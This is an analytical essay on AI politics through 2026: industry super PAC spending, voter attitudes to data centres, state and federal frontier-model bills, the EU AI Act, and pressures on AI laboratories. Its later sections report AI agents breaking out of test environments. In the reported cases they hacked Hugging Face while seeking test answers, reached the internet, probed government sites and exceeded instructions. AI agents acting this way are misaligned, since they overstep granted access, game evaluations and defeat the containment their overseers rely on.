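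Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%, in a state where Democrats rarely win. If about 2.2% of voters had switched from Andrews to Graham, the two would have tied. In national polls, about 3% of voters named data centres as their most important issue. If South Carolina was similar and only those voters could be swayed, the issue decided the race only if nearly three-quarters of them switched from Graham to Andrews because of it, which is unlikely. But in one survey, 33% said candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote at least somewhat. If the issue could sway all of those people, only about one in 15 would have had to switch.

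Kansas is a rough comparison. AI groups spent only $81,000 there to help the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, and he lost too. Evidently, a Republican could lose a normally safe Senate seat that year even when the AI industry had not spent millions of dollars on the race.

### Safe seats and close races

Both networks had strong results before November. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, and two more had primaries still to come. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost.

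Such records are weak evidence of influence if most of the candidates would have won anyway. White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that super PACs spread small sums among likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their own win rates. The best figures are for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. The AI super PACs also won every race in which their candidate was the favourite.

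White's most quoted totals combine AI with cryptocurrency. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), she reports that the side backed by either industry lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losers. But more than $64 million of crypto money went into the Ohio Senate race alone, and she lists no AI spending there or in two of the other defeats.

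The table uses White's and Sataua's figures for AI groups in some of the closest races.

| Race | AI group and what it spent | Result for its side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a data centre group, $4.8 million for a Republican | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for a Republican in the primary | Lost |
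| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for a Democrat | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, $857,000 for a Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for a Republican in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $263,000 for a Republican in the primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against a Republican | Won |
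| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, about $2.1 million for Republicans | Lost all four |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races and Public First's won two of four, but party explains the results better than AI policy does. Nine of the ten Republicans backed by these groups lost. In the two races where a side helped a Democrat, that side won. If voters had mainly been rejecting the industry's case for light regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than the rest.

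Other wealthy donors did badly on the same night. Gioino (2026) notes in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, as did the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson in their own races.

Leading the Future had mostly stayed out of the close races by then. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. A network seeking allies in Congress also has good reason to focus on primaries, where few people vote and the winner of a safe seat can hold it for decades. But Leading the Future ended the year with just over $20 million unspent, which suggests it did not expect more advertising to help.

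### Did voters punish AI?

The Sumter Item's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) called the elections a "stunning rebuke" to the AI industry. Democrats who firmly opposed data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Local votes that day also went overwhelmingly against data centres.

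Surveys of voters are a better test of public opinion than the list of winners, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Lundry (2026) compares several in *Data Center Doldrums*.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | about 25% |
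| TrueDot, asked directly how much data centres influenced their vote | "A lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether data centres influenced their vote at all | They did | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

TrueDot assigned its respondents at random to the two versions of the question about influence, so the wording alone explains most of the 24-point gap. When people are asked how much something mattered, they tend to give it some credit. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, though it too assumes that people know why they voted as they did. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number. But in an NBC poll before the election, 3% of voters also named AI data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

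Other issues ranked much higher. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part voters could see. The most common worry about data centres among TrueDot's respondents was higher electricity bills, which 23% named, while 15% named harms from AI.

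Opposition to data centres also didn't stop people from voting for their usual party. In CBS's exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but 87% of Democrats were opposed, and nearly all of them would presumably have voted Democratic anyway.

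Newsweek tried to test the claim by scoring members of Congress on AI policy, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "AI boosters". That figure means little without the number of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans generally scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centres, so almost any large Republican defeat would have removed many boosters.

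Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Campaigns may also have used these ads most in districts that were hard to win, so the comparison doesn't show that the ads backfired. In Nebraska, ads attacked the Republican senator Pete Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta, but he beat his independent opponent by more than six points.

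The issue may have been decisive in some districts. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to New Jersey's 2nd, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. But Democrats did about four points better nationally than public information had suggested, according to Yglesias (2026) in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, so an unexpected win can be explained without a local cause.

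On this evidence, data centres probably helped Democrats a little, mostly by giving them a concrete way to talk about high bills. That gives politicians much more reason to regulate electricity prices and building sites than to restrict the training of frontier models, which few of these surveys covered separately.

### Trying to persuade the public

The industry also advertised outside elections. In late 2025, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. Common Dreams reports that the group opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt them. Meta ran television advertisements in which residents of Altoona, Iowa, praised the jobs its data centre had brought.

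Much of the argument was about China. Wealthy supporters of the pro-AI groups say they are trying to stop the United States from losing the race to build AI, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). But in September's AP-NORC poll, far fewer Americans thought it highly important to compete with China than to keep AI under human control.

Public opinion moved against the industry during these campaigns. In a January Politico poll, 37% of Americans said they would support a data centre within three miles of their home, and 28% said they would oppose one. By July, 24% would support one and 41% would oppose it, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). Fear of job losses also grew, despite the promises of new jobs. The advertisements didn't reverse the trend, though support might have fallen further without them.

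The industry had much less control over the message than the food companies had in California. Candidates and other groups spent $311 million in 137 races on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, according to the advertising tracker AdImpact, cited in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats spent $234 million of that. Some of the advertisements also covered other subjects, but the full $311 million was nearly four times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

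The Democrats' advertisements may have been more persuasive. Climate Power, a campaign group, says that in August neither party had an advantage on data centres among voters in battleground districts. By election day its pollster found Democrats 21 points ahead on the issue. The group wants stricter rules for data centres and chose which results to publish, but voters may plausibly have shifted towards the side that spent three times as much.

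### What the money may still buy

In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". As a rival of Leading the Future, Public First had an interest in saying so, but voters had also rejected several of the Republicans it backed.

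Altman may be too pessimistic about lobbying. Super PACs can help an industry by making legislators cautious, even if the industry remains unpopular. Fairshake spent heavily on candidates from both parties in 2024, when few voters were thinking about cryptocurrency, and Congress passed a law the industry wanted the following year. This is close to the quiet politics Culpepper described.

AI companies will find that harder to repeat while candidates can win applause by attacking them. White argues that Fairshake's influence depended partly on politicians' fear of it, and they have less to fear now that it has failed to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. But Leading the Future helped elect some members in safe seats, who will vote on technical bills that hardly any of their constituents follow.

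## Laws on AI models, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier models, but none is designed to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Public opinion helped defeat attempts in Congress to cancel state laws. It did much less to help bills that would have restricted the models themselves, and governors vetoed or weakened those bills. The federal government's strongest known action against frontier models relied on an existing export law.

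### California's SB 1047

In 2023, OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation, but Congress passed none. When Altman testified again in May 2025, he saw no need for regulation, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025).

California acted first. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 calculations to train. Before training one, a company would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It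 also required yearly outside audits.

In a July 2024 poll by the pro-regulation Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 59% of Californian voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted a veto, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The wording probably explains most of the difference. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they were reacting to the description they read. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although few small start-ups could spend $100 million training a model.

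California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and said it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of the state's members of Congress had also opposed it.

A veto carried little political risk for Newsom. He could not run for governor again, few people were likely to base their vote on the bill, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years. His office pointed out that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, including some against deepfakes. Those bills dealt with harms that voters already recognised and did not restrict the training of frontier models.

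### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics for an alternative, and in June 2025 they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. An early version would eventually have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto.

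New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

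| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
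| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act could directly stop a model. The closest they come is requiring developers to follow their published plans. California can fine a company for releasing a model with certain abilities if the company had promised not to. But the company can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, because SB 53 counts a developer as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million.

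Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable, since regulators can't write good safety tests without knowing what companies have found. Much also depends on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

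Public opinion probably helped keep the subject under discussion after the 2024 veto, but it doesn't explain the terms of these laws. Polls gave governors no reason to remove audits or reduce fines. Both governors settled on terms close to what the more cooperative companies would accept, much as Congress did with food labels in 2016.

### Two attempts to cancel state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

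The Senate was less united than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The outcome had depended on a few Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups had also lobbied against the moratorium.

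Voters were on the same side. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a survey from that May in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. But public opinion probably mattered less than governors and attorneys general defending their own powers. They could reach senators directly, and they would have cared about the moratorium even without any polls.

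Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to include it in the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and directing other agencies to withhold some federal money from those states.

The same popular position won in July but lost in December because the two decisions needed different people's consent. The moratorium needed a majority in the Senate, so its opponents only had to persuade a few senators to vote against it. The order needed only the signature of a president who cannot run for a third term and whose technology advisers wanted it, so voters who disliked it had nobody to lobby.

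But the order was much weaker than the moratorium. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law too. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states, but this effect is hard to measure because state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and most bills fail anyway.

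In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework focused on preempting state laws and protecting children, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*. Over the following months, members of Congress proposed less and less preemption.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have suspended state laws for three years instead of ten, and only those that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups still opposed the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework so far but thought its suspension of state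 laws would do more harm than the rest would do good. By December none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws.

### Hacking models and a voluntary accord

Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, the administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI, and its AI policy had consisted mainly of trying to preempt state safety laws.

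According to a statement by the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department later used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The limit was binding but temporary, and Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in November. Public opinion may have made the decision easier, but there is no sign that it prompted the shutdown.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress began to demand rules on containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such rules to a bill he had co-sponsored.

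On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal law that states could add to. It argued that voluntary agreements would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

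On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms are not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

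The companies that signed the accord must hire outside auditors and have internal safety teams by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord gives nobody the power to fine a company that misses a deadline, but the administration could still punish the company through, for example, export controls or government contracts.

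The accord's terms are modest and most of the leading companies joined together, which are the features that Malhotra and colleagues found most effective at reducing demand for a law. Yet members of Congress proposed stricter bills after the accord than before it, perhaps partly because the companies themselves were asking for regulation. The White House is also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), in which case it may become the basis for a law.

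A weak law could reduce public pressure for regulation more than a pledge could. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the bill Obernolte and Trahan had introduced, and feared it would prevent stronger legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation the next month.

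### The federal bills

Congress has produced many AI bills and passed very few. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. That week, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

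Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By December there were three serious proposals on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

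**The FRONTIER Act** is the least strict. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, only seven weeks after publishing the draft it came from (LessWrong, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). It required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. The text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

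Supporters of the original bill included Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's revised version would no longer preempt stronger state laws. It would require companies to submit to evaluation but set no binding federal safety standards for them to meet. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Scott Peters, an original co-sponsor, had praised the July bill for replacing separate state standards with uniform ones, so some of its first supporters may like the new version less.

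**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which might make it easier for Republicans to accept. No Republican had backed it by then.

**The SAFE AI Act** is stricter still. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

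The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy also stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards, so protecting state laws may have helped win her support.

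Any of these bills would have to be reintroduced in January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which the Democrats can't reach alone. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. He has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would help China, but his administration's reviews of models suggest he might sign a narrower bill.

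Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the delayed measures would begin in December 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office.

### Did public opinion produce these bills?

Public opinion on AI changed much less in 2026 than Congress's position did. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between February and September, while members of Congress went from drafting bills that would preempt state AI laws to drafting bills that would require licences. More Americans came to consider AI a priority, which may have persuaded some politicians that the subject deserved their attention. But most of the increase in Navigator's figures came after August, by which time the FRONTIER Act already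 existed.

The sponsors mostly cite incidents and warnings from inside the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) pointed to experts, executives and the recent loss of control over AI agents. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says a separate bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves responds directly to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Lieu's office, however, cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their models down.

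Politicians prefer to appear to follow evidence rather than polls, so their stated reasons may understate the public's influence. Still, the order of events suggests that incidents put the bills on the agenda and public opinion made them politically safe to support. Public opinion may also have made preemption harder to defend, since voters had opposed it from the start.

### Europe's new powers and postponed duties

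The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with $10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

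Another part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Its main duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

European opinion had little to do with the timing of either change. Legislators had fixed the August date for the Commission's new powers two years earlier. They had added the rules on general-purpose models in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, so publicity about AI probably mattered at that stage. The postponement of the high-risk duties went against what most Europeans seemed to want. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% thought AI at work needed careful management, and the duties cover uses such as recruitment software.

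Business had better access to the people making the decision. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They also had a practical argument, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. Civil liberties groups objected to the delay, but few voters knew about it, which largely fits Culpepper's description of quiet politics.

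Public attention influenced another part of the same amending law. In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, which caused outrage in many countries. Legislators then added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the law, which also postponed the high-risk duties. The ban took effect on 2 December.

According to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans to use its new powers to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, because agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the AI Act. If they are right, the Commission can restrict what a company sells but not the experiments that led to the planned investigations.

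### Disclosure, use and training

| What the measure binds | In force or signed | Proposed, delayed or vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law | Reports and audits in the FRONTIER Act |
| Release or use | EU rules on general-purpose models, EU ban on nudification apps | MONITOR Act licences, powers to block models in all three federal bills, EU duties for high-risk uses |
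| Training itself | None | SB 1047, SAFE AI Act |

Some measures belong in more than one row. The EU's rules, for example, also require disclosure, and a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to train it. The table omits the White House accord because it is not binding.

Disclosure laws have passed most easily because they require little change from companies. Several laboratories already published safety plans, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. Laws on particular uses have a different advantage because voters can see who is harmed. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills that month on online harms to children, including harm from chatbots, and many of the narrower ones had bipartisan support.

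A limit on training AI models could cause a company to lose its lead over competitors, and the harm it would prevent has not happened yet. Most Americans support requiring companies to get official approval before they release advanced models, but that requirement would not stop a company from using an unreleased model for its own research.

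## What has changed the conduct of AI laboratories

No American law limits how a company trains a frontier model, so the laboratories have mostly decided for themselves when to slow down. They have changed their plans several times since 2018, usually because of their own employees or an accident. Customers have also won changes, but only ones that required little of the laboratories.

### Google's staff revolt

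In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The following spring more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Most of the public had probably never heard of Maven. Google's employees had influence because AI engineers were scarce and rival companies would have hired them, and because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Their protest limited what Google did, but the programme continued because other contractors took over the work.

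Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. Google's staff also had less power over the company by then. In 2024 it had fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

### What users have won

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model seemed colder, and some had come to think of the old one as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. These customers had pressed the company for more access to a model rather than for restraint. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

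The same month, a dispute over military contracts tested whether users would also demand limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that more people were uninstalling ChatGPT after the deal, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

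OpenAI changed the terms of its Pentagon deal within three days. The new wording forbids the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers. The first version mentioned only "private information", which would have left purchased location and browsing records available, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

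This is probably the clearest case of public anger changing a laboratory's decision, although employees were objecting at the same time. But OpenAI kept the contract, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the Pentagon may still use the system for "all lawful purposes" and that the added wording does not cover weapons. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, which, if true, means the department gave up very little.

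### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its safety rules in February 2026, in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The new version dropped the commitment to do this alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

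Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, which moved the company away from what most people told pollsters they wanted. But few voters could have known about the policy, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change, which is the usual weakness of a voluntary promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to their test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

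OpenAI then made three decisions to stop or delay work, and each time it gave a technical reason.

| Decision in 2026 | What it stopped | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release | The break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities |
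| Pause announced in late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet through a gap in the company's controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 28 September | The release of that model | It "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the company's two-week pause in August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the pause ended.

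The document does not mention public opinion, though a company would seldom admit to following the polls. Anthropic is a better test of public opinion's influence, because it faced the same hostile public. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but its incidents were less severe. That difference explains the two companies' decisions better than public opinion does.

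OpenAI also faced pressure from its staff. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

Publicity may have contributed more in September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped only the training run in which the agent had reached the internet on 20 September, and later decided to pause the rest. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that news of the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing the laboratories to slow down, but President Trump told reporters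 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, as Reuters reported later that month in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). None of these pauses was binding, since OpenAI alone decided when each would end.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers more directly. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives met Trump to sign the White House accord, so OpenAI also had a reason to look responsible that week. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

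### California's lawsuit

OpenAI may also have feared the courts. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about them. He says in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem and that the state was singling it out (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

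Bonta announced his investigation in September, so it cannot explain the August pause. But Florida had sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to consumers, and the company's lawyers must have expected more cases after the break-in.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits from the violations. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, because it would be a binding limit.

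Bonta is an elected official, so public hostility to AI may have made the case more attractive to him. But he is relying on existing unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he doesn't need new rules on AI.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible for the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day 1,134 people signed it, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them.

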